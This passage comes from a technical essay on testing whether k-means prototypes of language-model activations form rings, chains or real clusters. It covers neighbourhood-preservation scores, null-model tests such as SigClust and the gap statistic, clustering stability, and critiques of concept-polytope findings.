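K-means prototypes have no grid, so the measures for self-organizing maps do not apply to them directly. Manifold learning, also called dimensionality reduction, has measures of whether points placed close together on a line or a plane were close in the original high-dimensional data. These measures need only two rankings of each point's neighbours, one from the data and one from the layout. The layout can be a plot, a grid, a graph or just a claimed order, such as the calendar order of the weekdays.

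### Trustworthiness and continuity

A layout can put distant points side by side, which creates false neighbours, or move close points apart, which loses true ones. Venna and Kaski, in *Local multidimensional scaling*, score the two errors separately, with measures they first proposed in 2001. Take N points and neighbourhoods of size k. Let U(i) be the points that are among the k nearest to point i in the layout but not in the data, and V(i) the points that are among the k nearest in the data but not in the layout. Let r(i,j) be the rank of j among the neighbours of i in the data, where the nearest has rank 1, and s(i,j) its rank in the layout. Then

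trustworthiness T(k) = 1 − c Σ_i Σ_{j∈U(i)} (r(i,j) − k)

continuity C(k) = 1 − c Σ_i Σ_{j∈V(i)} (s(i,j) − k)

c = 2 / (Nk(2N − 3k − 1))

With k = 10, a false neighbour that is actually the 12th nearest adds 2 to the penalty, and one that is actually the 500th nearest adds 490. For k below N/2, the factor c makes the score 0 when the layout exactly reverses all the ranks. Kaski, Nikkilä and colleagues, in *Trustworthiness and metrics in visualizing similarity of gene expression*, report that random neighbourhoods score about 0.5, so a trustworthiness of 0.75 is halfway between chance and a perfect score.

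Suppose eight prototypes lie evenly spaced on a circle, and someone lays them out on a line from 1 to 8. With k = 2, prototypes 2 to 7 have the same two neighbours in both arrangements, so the only errors come from prototypes 1 and 8, at the ends of the line. For example, the two nearest to prototype 1 are 2 and 8 on the circle but 2 and 3 on the line.

- Prototype 3 is a false neighbour. On the circle it ties with prototype 7 for third place. If we break the tie in the layout's favour, its rank is 3 and it costs 1.
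- Prototype 8 is a missing neighbour. On the line it has rank 7, so it costs 5.

The other end of the line has the same errors in mirror image, which brings the totals to 2 and 10. Here c is 1/72, so

T(2) = 1 − 2/72 ≈ 0.97

C(2) = 1 − 10/72 ≈ 0.86

Joining the two ends into a ring would raise both scores to 1, so the whole loss comes from the cut between 8 and 1. Continuity falls further because the cut puts true neighbours at opposite ends of the line, while the false neighbours that replace them are only one place too far away.

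Kaski and colleagues argue that trustworthiness matters more when exploring data, because a false neighbour misleads the viewer, while a missing one only means an overlooked discovery. For testing a shape, continuity is at least as important, because it drops when a ring becomes a line in the picture. Readers also need to check how each paper defines the two scores. *Creating User-steerable Projections with Interactive Semantic Mapping* (2025) defines trustworthiness as the share of close points in the data that stay close in the picture, which most other work would call continuity.

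### The co-ranking matrix

Lee and Verleysen, in *Quality assessment of nonlinear dimensionality reduction based on K-ary neighborhoods*, put all the rank errors into one table, the co-ranking matrix. Its entry q_ab is the number of ordered pairs (i, j) for which j has rank a in the data and rank b in the layout. A perfect layout has N in every diagonal cell and zeros elsewhere. False neighbours fall in the block where a > k and b ≤ k, and missing neighbours in the block where a ≤ k and b > k. Trustworthiness and continuity are weighted sums over these two blocks.

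Both blocks always contain the same number of pairs, because every neighbourhood has exactly k places and each false neighbour takes the place of a missing one. The example has two of each, so the difference between 0.97 and 0.86 comes entirely from the weights. Lee and Verleysen therefore warn against taking the comparison with precision and recall, two scores from information retrieval, too literally. *Self-motion as a structural prior for coherent and robust formation* (2025) uses that comparison to assess whether a neural network's internal space preserves the neighbourhoods of physical space, and reports the harmonic mean of the two scores. For the cut circle, the harmonic mean of 0.97 and 0.86 is 0.91, which doesn't show that most of the loss is in continuity.

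The upper-left block gives a simpler score, the share of true neighbours that the layout keeps:

Q(k) = (1/(kN)) Σ_{a≤k} Σ_{b≤k} q_ab

A random layout keeps a share of k/(N − 1) on average. Subtracting this share gives the local continuity meta-criterion of Chen and Buja. But the highest possible value of that criterion changes with k, so the software documentation by Kraemer, in *R_NX*, gives a rescaled version:

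R(k) = ((N − 1)Q(k) − k) / (N − 1 − k)

R is 0 for a random layout and 1 for a perfect one. The cut circle keeps 14 of 16 neighbours, so Q(2) is 0.875. Chance would give 0.286, so R(2) is 0.825.

### A graph for prototypes without a grid

The activations can supply the links that k-means prototypes lack. For the topographic function, Forest and colleagues link the two prototypes nearest to each activation, and this rule also works without a grid. The distance between any two prototypes is then the number of steps along the links, or the total length of those steps. The links also give an estimate of the arrangement, so no one has to choose between a ring and a chain in advance. Eight k-means prototypes on an evenly filled circle get eight links that form a closed ring, and eight on a one-dimensional Gaussian get seven links that form a chain.

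The graph is a useful reference for testing a claimed layout, such as whether the calendar order of seven weekday prototypes agrees with the graph's links. Testing the graph itself requires activations that were not used to build it, because otherwise the test would be circular.

The links can form a closed ring even when the activations don't fill the circle. Seven tight clusters evenly spaced on a circle give the same ring as an evenly filled circle, because the points on each side of a cluster are slightly closer to the neighbour on that side. With uneven spacing, tight clusters can also break the ring. In Llama's weekday ring, the gaps between neighbouring days range from 44 to 60 degrees. If a day had a 44-degree gap on one side and a 60-degree gap on the other, only activations more than 8 degrees from the day's mean, towards the farther neighbour, would link to that neighbour. If no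 cluster extends that far from its mean, the widest gap has no link and the graph is a chain or several pieces.

### When many activations share a prototype

Activations that share a prototype are at distance zero from each other on the map. Suppose 800 activations are evenly spaced around a circle and each of eight prototypes represents 100 of them. With k = 10, an activation's ten nearest on the map can be any ten of the 99 others with the same prototype. The prototypes and their links are perfect whichever ten are chosen, but trustworthiness is 1 if those ten happen to be the activation's true nearest neighbours and about 0.83 if they are the farthest of the 99.

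Researchers use at least three rules for such ties. Venna and Kaski calculate the best and worst cases and report their average, here about 0.92. Forest and colleagues include all tied points and reduce the weight of each error accordingly. Lee and Verleysen rank tied points by their position in the data file. That rule is risky with so many ties, because the first few activations in the file would become the map neighbours of all the others with the same prototype.

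Early users of the measures had fewer ties. Kaski and colleagues placed 1,410 yeast genes on a map of 500 units, about three genes per unit. They also measured distance along the grid by adding up the distances between neighbouring prototypes, which avoids many of the ties that counting steps would produce. With a few prototypes and many activations, it's simpler to compare the prototypes, as in the example of the cut circle, and to report the best and worst case for any remaining ties.

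### High scores for wrong arrangements

All of these scores depend on k. For the line of eight prototypes, raising k from 2 to 4 lowers trustworthiness from 0.97 to 0.79 and continuity from 0.86 to 0.67, although the layout has not changed. So researchers often plot the scores for many values of k.

Even a whole curve of Q(k) can be hard to interpret. In *How to Evaluate Dimensionality Reduction?*, Lueks, Mokbel and colleagues (2011) point out that k sets both which neighbours count as relevant and which changes of rank count as errors. Q(k) ignores a neighbour's drop from rank 1 to rank k but counts a drop from k to k + 1 as an error. Lueks and colleagues took a row of equally spaced points and swapped them in pairs. No rank changed by more than four places, yet Q(k) showed errors at every k, because some point always crossed the cutoff at rank k. They propose separate parameters for the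 size of the neighbourhood and the size of error to tolerate.

These measures can also give a bad map a high score, which is a more serious problem for claims about shape. With 1,000 points on the circle instead of eight, and k = 10, the same cut leaves continuity at 0.997 and trustworthiness at almost exactly 1. If we divide the circle into ten arcs of 100 points and put the arcs on the line in any order, only the five points nearest to each end of an arc lose any true neighbours, so trustworthiness, continuity and Q(10) all stay at about 0.97 or above. Nearly all of the more than three million possible orders are useless as descriptions of the circle.

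Lee and Verleysen (2010) show the same effect with real algorithms in *Scale-independent quality criteria for dimensionality reduction*. They used two methods to flatten 1,000 points from a hollow sphere onto a plane. One method pressed the two hemispheres on top of each other, and its average Q(k) over small neighbourhoods was 0.53. The other tore the sphere and laid the halves side by side, and averaged 0.975. The second picture is a much better guide to which points are close, but a viewer would see two discs instead of a sphere.

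Larger values of k help, as does a measure of coarse order such as topological correlation. Lueks and colleagues also suggest colouring each point by its own contribution to the score. On the cut circle, only points near the two ends of the line would stand out, which would show where the tear is even when the average score is 0.997.

### Folds and shortcuts

When a curve bends back on itself, the points nearest to each other in straight-line distance may belong to different parts of it. Suppose two parallel stretches of a curve are 0.5 apart, and neighbouring points along each stretch are 0.1 apart. A point's eight nearest neighbours are on its own stretch, four on each side, but larger neighbourhoods include points from the opposite stretch. A layout that correctly unrolls the curve separates these neighbours, which lowers its continuity score. A layout that presses the two stretches together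 avoids this penalty.

One remedy is to measure distance along a graph of nearest neighbours, as Isomap does and as Modell and colleagues did for the concept of years. But a false link in the graph can change the kind of shape as well as the distances. A single link across the open end of a U-shaped curve turns it into a ring, so a concept with two extremes would appear cyclic.

Too few links are also a problem, because the neighbour graph can fall into separate pieces. In Venna and Kaski's test set of 1,000 points in six clusters, this happened unless every point had more than 63 neighbours. With that many links, paths become almost straight lines and the benefit of the graph disappears. They also tried keeping the neighbourhoods small and repeatedly joining two pieces by the shortest possible link until everything was connected. Some methods did better with larger neighbourhoods and others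 with the added links. For the weekdays, adding links has a drawback. It joins seven separate clusters with exactly six links, which can form a chain or a branching tree but not a ring.

Using distances along a graph does not reliably improve a layout either. Lee and Verleysen compared straight-line and graph distances on a noisy sheet rolled into a spiral. Switching to graph distances raised one method's local score from 0.67 to 0.73 but lowered t-SNE's from 0.70 to 0.64.

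### Noise, nearly equal distances and hubs

In spaces with thousands of dimensions, distances between points tend to become nearly equal, which makes nearest neighbours unreliable. This happens with 1,000 activations on the noisy ring, a circle of radius 1 with noise of standard deviation 0.05 in 4,000 other coordinates. The noise alone makes squared distances from any one activation vary with a standard deviation of 0.39, which is about how much moving 36 degrees along the ring adds to the squared distance. An activation's ten true neighbours on the ring are all within 2 degrees of it, but by a rough calculation, only about 8 percent of them are among its ten nearest in activation space.

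Suppose a method recovers the ring perfectly. Compared with the noisy activations, its layout would have a neighbour overlap Q(10) of 0.08 but a trustworthiness of about 0.91. The overlap is low because noise changes most of each point's 10 nearest neighbours. Trustworthiness is high because a point's close neighbours on the ring still rank about 100th out of 999 by distance in activation space, on average. Neither number is much use for judging the shape unless we know what a perfect layout would score at the same level of noise.

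If each prototype is the mean of 100 activations, the noise in squared distances between prototypes falls from 0.39 to less than 0.01. This is a good reason to compare prototypes rather than individual activations.

The noise also creates hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. On the noisy ring, the squared length of the noise in an activation averages 10, with a standard deviation of 0.22. An activation whose squared noise length is two standard deviations below average is closer to every other point, so it would be among the ten nearest neighbours of roughly 50 activations instead of the usual 10. An activation two standard deviations above average would be a near neighbour of very few others.

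Prototypes can become hubs because their clusters are large. A prototype averaged from 20 activations has noise with a squared length of 0.5, compared with 0.01 for one averaged from 1,000. For activations outside both clusters, this difference adds 0.49 to the squared distance to the smaller cluster's prototype. With 16 prototypes on the ring, that is about three times the squared distance between neighbouring prototypes, so the small cluster may lose links that it should have. Comparing the number of links to each prototype with the size of its cluster would help test for this effect.

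### Lessons from t-SNE and UMAP

The most popular methods for plotting high-dimensional data are t-SNE and UMAP. t-SNE converts distances into probabilities that two points are neighbours, both in the data and on the plane, and moves the points on the plane until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. UMAP is also designed to preserve neighbourhoods. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists the known artifacts of both methods: they can exaggerate the differences between clusters, hide variations in density and suggest paths that do not exist.

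Earlier theoretical work showed that t-SNE displays clusters correctly if the data consist of round, well-separated groups. But Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that the strength of the clusters in the data cannot always be inferred from the plot. They also proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as much farther away than all the others, however extreme an outlier it is. In one of their examples, the plot shows two obvious clusters although all distances in the data are nearly equal. Noise in activation space also produces nearly equal distances, so a t-SNE plot with separate groups of points is weak evidence for separate clusters of activations.

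Biologists use these plots to study which genes are active in individual cells, and have argued about them at length. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after reduction to two dimensions. The average Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the shared neighbours divided by all neighbours on either list, was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30. The reduction also changed which cell types were close to each other, with rank correlations of 0.4 or less. They then built a method that forces data into the shape of an elephant, and found that its plots preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that such plots are counterproductive even for exploration.

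Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected to the measures behind it, which tested only distances. They instead measured how many of a cell's neighbours in the plot were of the same type as the cell. The share was over 90 percent for t-SNE and UMAP, and under 62 percent for the elephant and for a plot of the first two principal components. A simulation with known cell types gave the same ranking. t-SNE and UMAP kept only between 15 and 40 percent of a cell's exact ten nearest neighbours, but the other two kept under 5 percent.

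Lause and colleagues have the better argument about the elephant, and t-SNE and UMAP plots are clearly not arbitrary. According to their reply, though, the plots kept members of a class together but distorted the distances between classes, and a researcher needs those distances to decide whether seven weekday clusters form a ring. Cell types also looked more separate in the plots than in the original data. Lause and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of high-dimensional distances, but the plots would look the same if the plotting method exaggerated the separation. Both sides advise against using the plots for quantitative analysis, and Lause and colleagues recommend them only for forming hypotheses to test with other methods.

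### How reliable are the scores?

Several recent studies have tested the measures themselves. In *Necessary but not Sufficient*, Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025) built layouts designed to score well but look wrong. Slides by Telea (2025) show one of these layouts next to an ordinary t-SNE plot of the same data.

| Score | t-SNE plot | Layout built to fool the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.99 | 0.98 |
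| Continuity | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Jaccard overlap of neighbours | 0.37 | 0.13 |

The Jaccard values correspond to keeping about 54 and 23 percent of the neighbours. Trustworthiness barely changed because, as on the noisy ring, replacing a neighbour with another point from the same region lowers it only slightly. Machado and colleagues found that misleadingly good scores are harder to produce on some measures than on others, and that producing one often also produces misleading scores on correlated measures. Adding the chance-corrected overlap is therefore a better safeguard than reporting trustworthiness and continuity together.

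Scores based on actual distances have a different weakness. *How Scale Breaks “Normalized Stress” and KL Divergence* (2025) shows that two common ones change when only the size of the plot changes. Scores based on ranks stay the same, because scaling doesn't affect the order of distances.

Most methods first estimate which points are related and then place them on the plane. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) argues that a bad score on the usual measures does not show which step went wrong, and proposes checking the estimated relations before looking at the layout. For prototypes, that would mean checking the links of the graph before drawing it. *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026) proposes a Gap Index for the empty areas of a plot. These areas matter here because an empty arc between two prototypes may be the only visible difference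 between clusters and a continuous ring.

Local and global scores can also disagree on activations from language models. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A global measure, which compares the dot products between all pairs of tokens, showed little change in the overall geometry, but the overlap of nearest neighbours did change. Chan and colleagues conclude that the training reorganised the local geometry. That may be right, but when distances are nearly equal, small changes in many coordinates can also replace most of the nearest neighbours.

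### Plotting prototypes over activations

Papers often support a set of prototypes by plotting them over the activations, as Piras and colleagues do for refusal. Such a plot tests very little, because a k-means prototype is the mean of its own activations, and PCA projects the mean of a group to the mean of the projected points. Each prototype therefore appears in the middle of its activations whatever shape the data have, even if they are pure noise. The same is true of a SOM whose neighbourhood has shrunk to nothing by the end of training.

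A PCA plot can still reveal a failure of coverage. Projecting points onto a plane never increases the distance between them, so a prototype that is far from all activations in the plot is at least that far from them in activation space. But a prototype in the middle of the plotted cloud can also be far from every activation, along directions that the plot leaves out.

Adding prototypes to a finished UMAP plot is even less informative. Chari and Pachter used a UMAP fitted to real cells to plot points spread uniformly through the high-dimensional space, and the plotted points took on a structure like that of the cells.

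## Whether there are clusters, how many, and whether they recur

The neighbourhood measures test how prototypes relate to each other, not whether the activations around them form separate groups. K-means returns K groups even when the data has no clusters, so researchers also run it on artificial data without clusters (a null model) and compare the results.

### What two prototypes explain by chance

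A common null model is a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the activations. It matches their centre and their spread in each direction, but has no clusters.

The simplest case is an isotropic Gaussian, with variance 1 in each of d dimensions. The best two prototypes cut it in half through the mean. Along the line that joins them, they explain 2/π of the variance, as on the one-dimensional Gaussian, and they explain nothing in the other d − 1 dimensions. The share of the total variance is therefore

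(2/π) / d

which is 64 percent for d = 1, 6.4 percent for d = 10 and 0.6 percent for d = 100. For a Gaussian whose spread differs between directions, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, give the general formula

(2/π) λ₁ / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

where the λ's are the variances along the principal axes, largest first.

The formula shows why the null model has to keep the data's covariance. Suppose two equally large, round clusters have centers 4 standard deviations apart in 100 dimensions. Two prototypes explain 3.9 percent of the variance, six times as much as on an isotropic Gaussian. But they would explain 3.1 percent on a single Gaussian with the same covariance, because it is also stretched along the line between the two centers. Only the remaining 0.8 percentage points are evidence of clusters.

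The null data also need the same number of points as the real data. If we split N structureless points into two groups at random, the group means explain 1/(N − 1) of the variance on average, in any number of dimensions. For 200 prompts, that is 0.5 percent. The formula for an isotropic Gaussian gives 0.016 percent in 4,000 dimensions, so using it instead of simulated data would make pure noise look about thirty times as clustered as expected.

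### Testing one Gaussian against two clusters

SigClust, a test that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2008, turns this comparison into a p-value. Huang and colleagues describe it in five steps.

1. Split the data with k-means at K = 2 and compute the cluster index, which is the squared error within the two clusters divided by the total squared error.
2. Estimate the variances along the principal axes.
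3. Simulate many data sets of the same size from a Gaussian with those variances.
4. Compute the cluster index of each simulated data set.
5. Find the share of simulated data sets whose index is as low as the real one.

SigClust defines a cluster as data from a single Gaussian, so a low p-value means only that the data are unlikely to come from one Gaussian. Huang and colleagues say that even uniform data may fail to count as a single cluster under this definition. For example, two prototypes explain 41 percent of the variance of the evenly filled ring, compared with 32 percent for a round Gaussian in the plane. With enough activations, SigClust would reject the single Gaussian, although the ring has no clusters.

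Concept scores can mislead in a similar way. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* reports that tokens with a concept mostly scored like background tokens, but with a long upper tail. Even in the most favourable layers, only about 40 percent of these concept tokens scored above the 98th percentile of the background. A mixture of two Gaussians, one narrow and one wide, would probably fit such scores better than a single Gaussian. The mixture would describe the tail correctly, but its better fit would be weak evidence for two kinds of token.

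The test can also go wrong when one direction has a huge variance, as happens with the very large coordinates of language models. SigClust originally raised every estimated variance below the noise level up to that level, which inflates the total variance when there are fewer points than dimensions. For 50 points from a single Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, with variance 1,000 in one direction and 1 in all others, the formula gives 32 percent as the share of variance that two prototypes explain. If I put Huang and colleagues' approximations for the original estimates into the same formula, the null model gives 22 percent, so an ordinary Gaussian would look clustered. Their correction shrinks the large variances and keeps the total variance right. But it produces false positives when the large variances are less extreme, so Huang and colleagues combine the two versions.

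Other tests change the null model. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) applies the idea to each split in a tree of clusters. A test by Maitra and colleagues uses a smaller number of round or elliptical clusters as its null model, which suits a researcher who already accepts three clusters and wants to test for a fourth.

### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed comparing the whole error curve with its expected course on structureless data. Let W_K be the sum of squared distances to the nearest of K prototypes. Then

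Gap(K) = average of log W_K over reference data sets − log W_K for the real data

The usual rule is to choose the smallest K for which Gap(K) is at least Gap(K + 1) minus one standard error. The reference points evenly fill a box whose sides follow either the original coordinates or the principal axes of the data.

The gap statistic can return K = 1, unlike the silhouette score. The table shows how much the gap differs from its value at K = 1 for very large samples from two shapes without clusters.

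| K | Gaussian line | Evenly filled ring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.37 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −0.63 | 0.28 |
| 8 | −0.79 | 0.9 |
| 16 | −0.89 | 1.6 |

On the Gaussian line the gap falls immediately, so the rule correctly picks one cluster. On the ring the gap keeps rising, roughly like log K, because the error falls as 1/K² there but only as 1/K on the reference data, which fill a square. The rule therefore finds no stopping point until K approaches the number of points in the sample. If the ring consisted of seven tight clusters instead, the gap would peak at K = 7. A gap that rises steadily without a peak is a sign of a thin, continuous shape, and the K at which the search ended is then not an estimate of the number of clusters.

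In high dimensions, the box is a problem because it does not preserve the data's covariance. A thousand draws from a Gaussian span about 6.5 standard deviations, and points spread evenly over that span have 3.5 times the variance of the Gaussian. For a coordinate of the ring, the box lowers the variance, since points spread evenly between −1 and 1 have only two thirds of the coordinate's variance. In the noisy ring, with 4,000 noise coordinates, the ring's plane holds 9 percent of the variance in the real data but about 2 percent in the box. The gap would partly reflect this mismatch, so a Gaussian with the fitted covariance is a better reference there.

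### Elbows, held-out likelihood and shapes without a K

The oldest way to choose K is to plot the error against K and look for a bend. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) call the belief that this elbow marks the right number "statistical folklore". Pérez-Reche (2026), in *The elbow statistic*, turns it into a test. With E_K for the error at K, the sharpness of the bend is

δ_K = (E_{K−1} − E_K) / (E_K − E_{K+1}) − 1

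so δ_K is large when the K-th prototype helped much more than the next one would. The test computes δ_K for every K, does the same on many structureless data sets, and corrects for having looked at many values of K.

For points that fill a D-dimensional region evenly, Pérez-Reche shows that δ_K approaches (1 + 2/D)/K, a smooth decline without a peak. δ₇ is 0.52 on the ring and above 100 on seven tight clusters with a standard deviation of 0.07 in each direction. The noise coordinates reduce this difference. With 1,000 activations, every extra prototype removes roughly another 0.01 of squared error just by fitting noise, which lowers δ₇ to about 0.3 on the ring and 5 on the clusters. The clusters would still stand out, but an analyst judging the plot by eye could easily miss the bend, because both curves would have a floor of about 10.

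With mixture models, we can choose the number of components, K, by fitting mixtures with several values of K and keeping the one that gives the highest average log probability to activations left out of the fit. If the data come from seven well-separated Gaussians, extra components only fit noise, so the best K stays near seven however many activations we collect. On a continuous manifold, each additional component describes the shape a little better, so the best K grows as we collect enough activations to estimate more components.

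Held-out quantization error behaves the same way. For a noisy ring, the K that minimizes it should grow with the cube root of the number of activations. This suggests a quick test, which is to choose K using an eighth of the activations and then again using all of them. If there are seven real clusters, K should be about seven both times, whereas on a ring the second K should be about twice the first. A continuous manifold has no correct K, so K only needs to be large enough to describe the manifold as finely as the purpose requires.

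However, growth in K does not prove that a shape is continuous. Pérez-Reche points out that clusters can contain smaller clusters, and the error curve then has several real elbows. For example, words for organisms divide into plants and animals, and animals divide into birds and fish.

### Refitting on resampled data

Real clusters should reappear when we collect new data. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) reviews the popular method based on this idea, which chooses the number of clusters, K, that gives the most similar clusters across samples. The reasoning is that the algorithm has to split a true cluster when K is too large and merge true clusters when K is too small, and which clusters it splits or merges depends on the sample.

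For self-organizing maps, de Bodt and colleagues retrain the map on 100 bootstrap samples of the data. The variation in quantization error between these maps can help in choosing the number of units, because a sudden rise as units are added suggests that prototypes are switching between clusters from one sample to the next. On three well-separated clusters, the variation was 1.5 percent of the mean error with 3 units, 8.9 percent with 6 and 6.0 percent with 9. On a single Gaussian, it stayed near 2 percent.

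Their other measure follows pairs of data points. For points i and j, it is the share of retrained maps in which the two land on nodes at most r steps apart. In a map without any order, this happens with probability v/U, where U is the number of nodes and v is the number of nodes within r steps, counting the node itself. Over B maps, the count differs from chance at the 5 percent level if it lies outside

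B(v/U) ± 1.96 √(B(v/U)(1 − v/U))

On a 7×7 map with r = 1, v/U is 9/49, or 18 percent, ignoring the edges. With B = 100, a pair is significant if its two points land together fewer than 11 or more than 25 times. But a bootstrap sample contains both points only about 40 percent of the time, and the other samples don't count, so 100 retrained maps yield about 40 usable results per pair.

De Bodt and colleagues tried this on economic data for 96 countries. They counted two countries as neighbors if they were within one step of each other on the map (r = 1), and 82 percent of the pairs were neighbors more or less often than chance would predict. Greece and Italy were neighbors in 58 percent of the maps, while Namibia and Uruguay never were. On measurements of more than 4,000 abalone shells, the results were close to those of an unordered map, which De Bodt and colleagues attribute to the lack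 of separate classes.

This test uses a map with no order as its baseline, so a chain fitted to the shapeless Gaussian line would also pass, just as it beats its shuffled copies. Passing is evidence that a neighbour relation will recur, but it does not show why.

### Stable for the wrong reason

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál showed in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006) that stability is a poor guide to the number of clusters. They cluster two independent samples and measure how often the results disagree about whether a random pair of points belongs in the same cluster. An algorithm is stable if this disagreement vanishes as the samples grow.

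They proved that an algorithm that finds the lowest possible error, such as an ideal k-means, is stable if only one clustering has that error. They also proved that it is unstable if several clusterings do and a symmetry of the data turns each of them into a different one. Neither condition requires the data to have clusters or to lack them.

Points spread evenly between 0 and 1 have no clusters, but k-means is stable for every K because there is only one best division, into K equal pieces. If the points instead fill two separate intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, with half of the points in each, K = 3 is the wrong number and k-means is unstable, because it can split either interval equally well. But if the right interval holds slightly more than half of the points, splitting it is always better, so K = 3 becomes stable even though there are still only two clusters. Ben-David and colleagues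 expect that real data are rarely symmetric, so large samples would make almost any K look stable.

Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) recovered part of the original idea by proving that the disagreement is small if few points lie near the boundaries between the best clusters. Well-separated clusters should therefore recur. They also gave counterexamples to the converse, in which clusters recur without being well separated. On this account, strong instability at a proposed K is a good reason to doubt that there are separate clusters, but not to doubt that the data have a shape.

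### Compare the curve, not the prototypes

The ring is the clearest example because every rotation of its prototypes fits equally well, so chance variation in the sample determines which rotation is chosen. For K = 8, two fits disagree on whether two points belong to the same group for about 8.3 percent of all pairs on average, however large the samples are. For two unrelated divisions into eight equal groups, the figure would be about 22 percent. For the featureless interval, it falls to zero as the samples grow, so ranking by stability would place the interval above the ring.

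Tibshirani and Walther proposed prediction strength for choosing K. The method clusters two halves of the data separately, then measures how often two points that share a cluster in one half are also assigned to the same prototype from the other half. On the ring, the average is 67 percent for every K above 1, below the 80 percent that users commonly require. The low score is correct evidence against clusters, but it is not a reason to discard the prototypes, which still describe the ring well.

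The surface that the prototypes trace should recur across fits, even if the prototypes slide along it. If we join the eight prototypes of each fit into a closed polygon, the polygons from two fits are never more than 0.075 apart, although matched prototypes can be up to 0.38 apart. With 16 prototypes, the polygons are at most 0.02 apart and matched prototypes at most 0.19.

For activations, the comparison could run as follows.

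1. Fit prototypes to two separate halves of the data.
2. In each half, link the two prototypes nearest to each activation.
3. Place points at equal intervals along the links of one fit and measure their distances to the nearest point on the links of the other. Then swap the fits.
4. Report the average and the largest distance, and whether both graphs are rings, chains or several pieces.
5. Repeat everything on Gaussian data with the same covariance.

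Noise also limits this. In the noisy ring, a prototype averaged from 125 activations is about 0.28 away from its true position. Noise alone therefore puts two independent prototypes about 0.4 apart, which obscures the distance between the polygons. The researcher then has to collect more activations or project both fits onto a few directions found on a third part of the data.

The pairwise measure of de Bodt and colleagues also avoids the problem of prototypes sliding between fits, because it never compares their positions. On a ring-shaped map with eight nodes, two activations 10 degrees apart on the circle always land within one step of each other, two activations 70 degrees apart do so in 44 percent of rotations, and opposite activations never do. Averaging over fits therefore recovers distance along the circle, even when every prototype's position differs from fit to fit.

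### Polytopes made of random words

A structure can recur in every sample and still appear for concepts that nobody would take seriously. The best-known case in interpretability is *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* by Park, Choe and colleagues (2024). They whitened Gemma's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token, and found that categories such as mammal, bird and fish formed the corners of a polytope. The step from a broad concept to a narrower one, such as from animal to mammal, was perpendicular to the vector for the broad concept.

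In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on five made-up categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated things. The plots again showed a polytope and right angles. Plots for animals also showed them when random vectors replaced the trained ones.

Two facts explain much of this. First, two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular (their cosine has a standard deviation of only 0.022), and whitening pushes the token vectors even closer to right angles. Second, when there are only a handful of points in so many dimensions, a point almost never lies inside the shape spanned by the others, so every point is almost always a corner. For the same reason, seven k-means centroids used as prototypes in a space with thousands of dimensions will practically always be the corners of a polytope, whatever the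 data.

The right angle between a broad concept and a narrower one can also follow from mere membership. Golechha and colleagues invent a category "blegg" that contains the tokens a, b and c, whose vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. Represent blegg by their mean, m = (a + b + c)/3. (They use the sum, for which the result below would be −2, but the argument needs the mean.) Then

m · (a − m) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

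for any three tokens, related or not.

In a comment on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, Park accepted that the original experiments lacked baselines and described new ones. When Park and colleagues paired narrow concepts with random broad ones, the right angles disappeared. I give this result little weight because it follows from arithmetic. If two vectors of equal length are perpendicular, their difference has a cosine of −0.71 with the one subtracted, so unrelated concepts fail the test even in a space where everything is perpendicular.

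Their other control is much better. It shuffles the vectors among the tokens, which destroys all meaning but keeps the membership of the categories. The right angles remained, as the blegg example predicts. Park and colleagues then estimated the broad and the narrow concept from separate sets of tokens, so that shared membership could no longer produce the right angles. With this change, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. Park also objected that the critique had plotted joy and sadness without estimating a vector for joy. With that vector included, the cosine between the sadness vector and the difference between the joy and sadness vectors was 0.68, far from the 0 of a right angle.

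The critique therefore undermines the polytopes as evidence, but more careful tests still support the hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers an explanation for it. Words that are close in the taxonomy of WordNet, a database that records which concepts are kinds of which others, appear near each other in text more often. Nava and Wyart derive from this alone that, apart from one direction along which all the words have nearly the same value, the direction of greatest variation should separate the broadest branches, such as plants from animals, and later directions should separate progressively finer ones. They found this pattern in word2vec, a simple word-embedding method, and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. On their account, the geometry is real but approximate, and it need not reflect any special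 mechanism for hierarchies.

A reader drew the nonsense categories again, this time from Gemma's own vocabulary, and found that these random categories also formed polytopes, but with corners closer to the centre than those of the animals. The plots had obscured this. The size of a structure can thus separate real concepts from random ones even when both form polytopes.

### When a language model judges the clusters

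Researchers often check clusters by reading examples, or by having a language model read them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows how poorly this check can distinguish between methods. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 50 random neurons from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and clustered the contexts that activate each neuron. Most of their methods used transcoders, which approximate part of a layer with a sparse sum of learned features. The baseline was k-means with 16 clusters.

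A Claude Sonnet model received ten typical contexts from each of two clusters and had to assign another context to one of the clusters. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Clustering method | Correct assignments |
|---|---|
| K-means | 93.3% |
| Four transcoders trained for the study | 91.8 to 93.7% |
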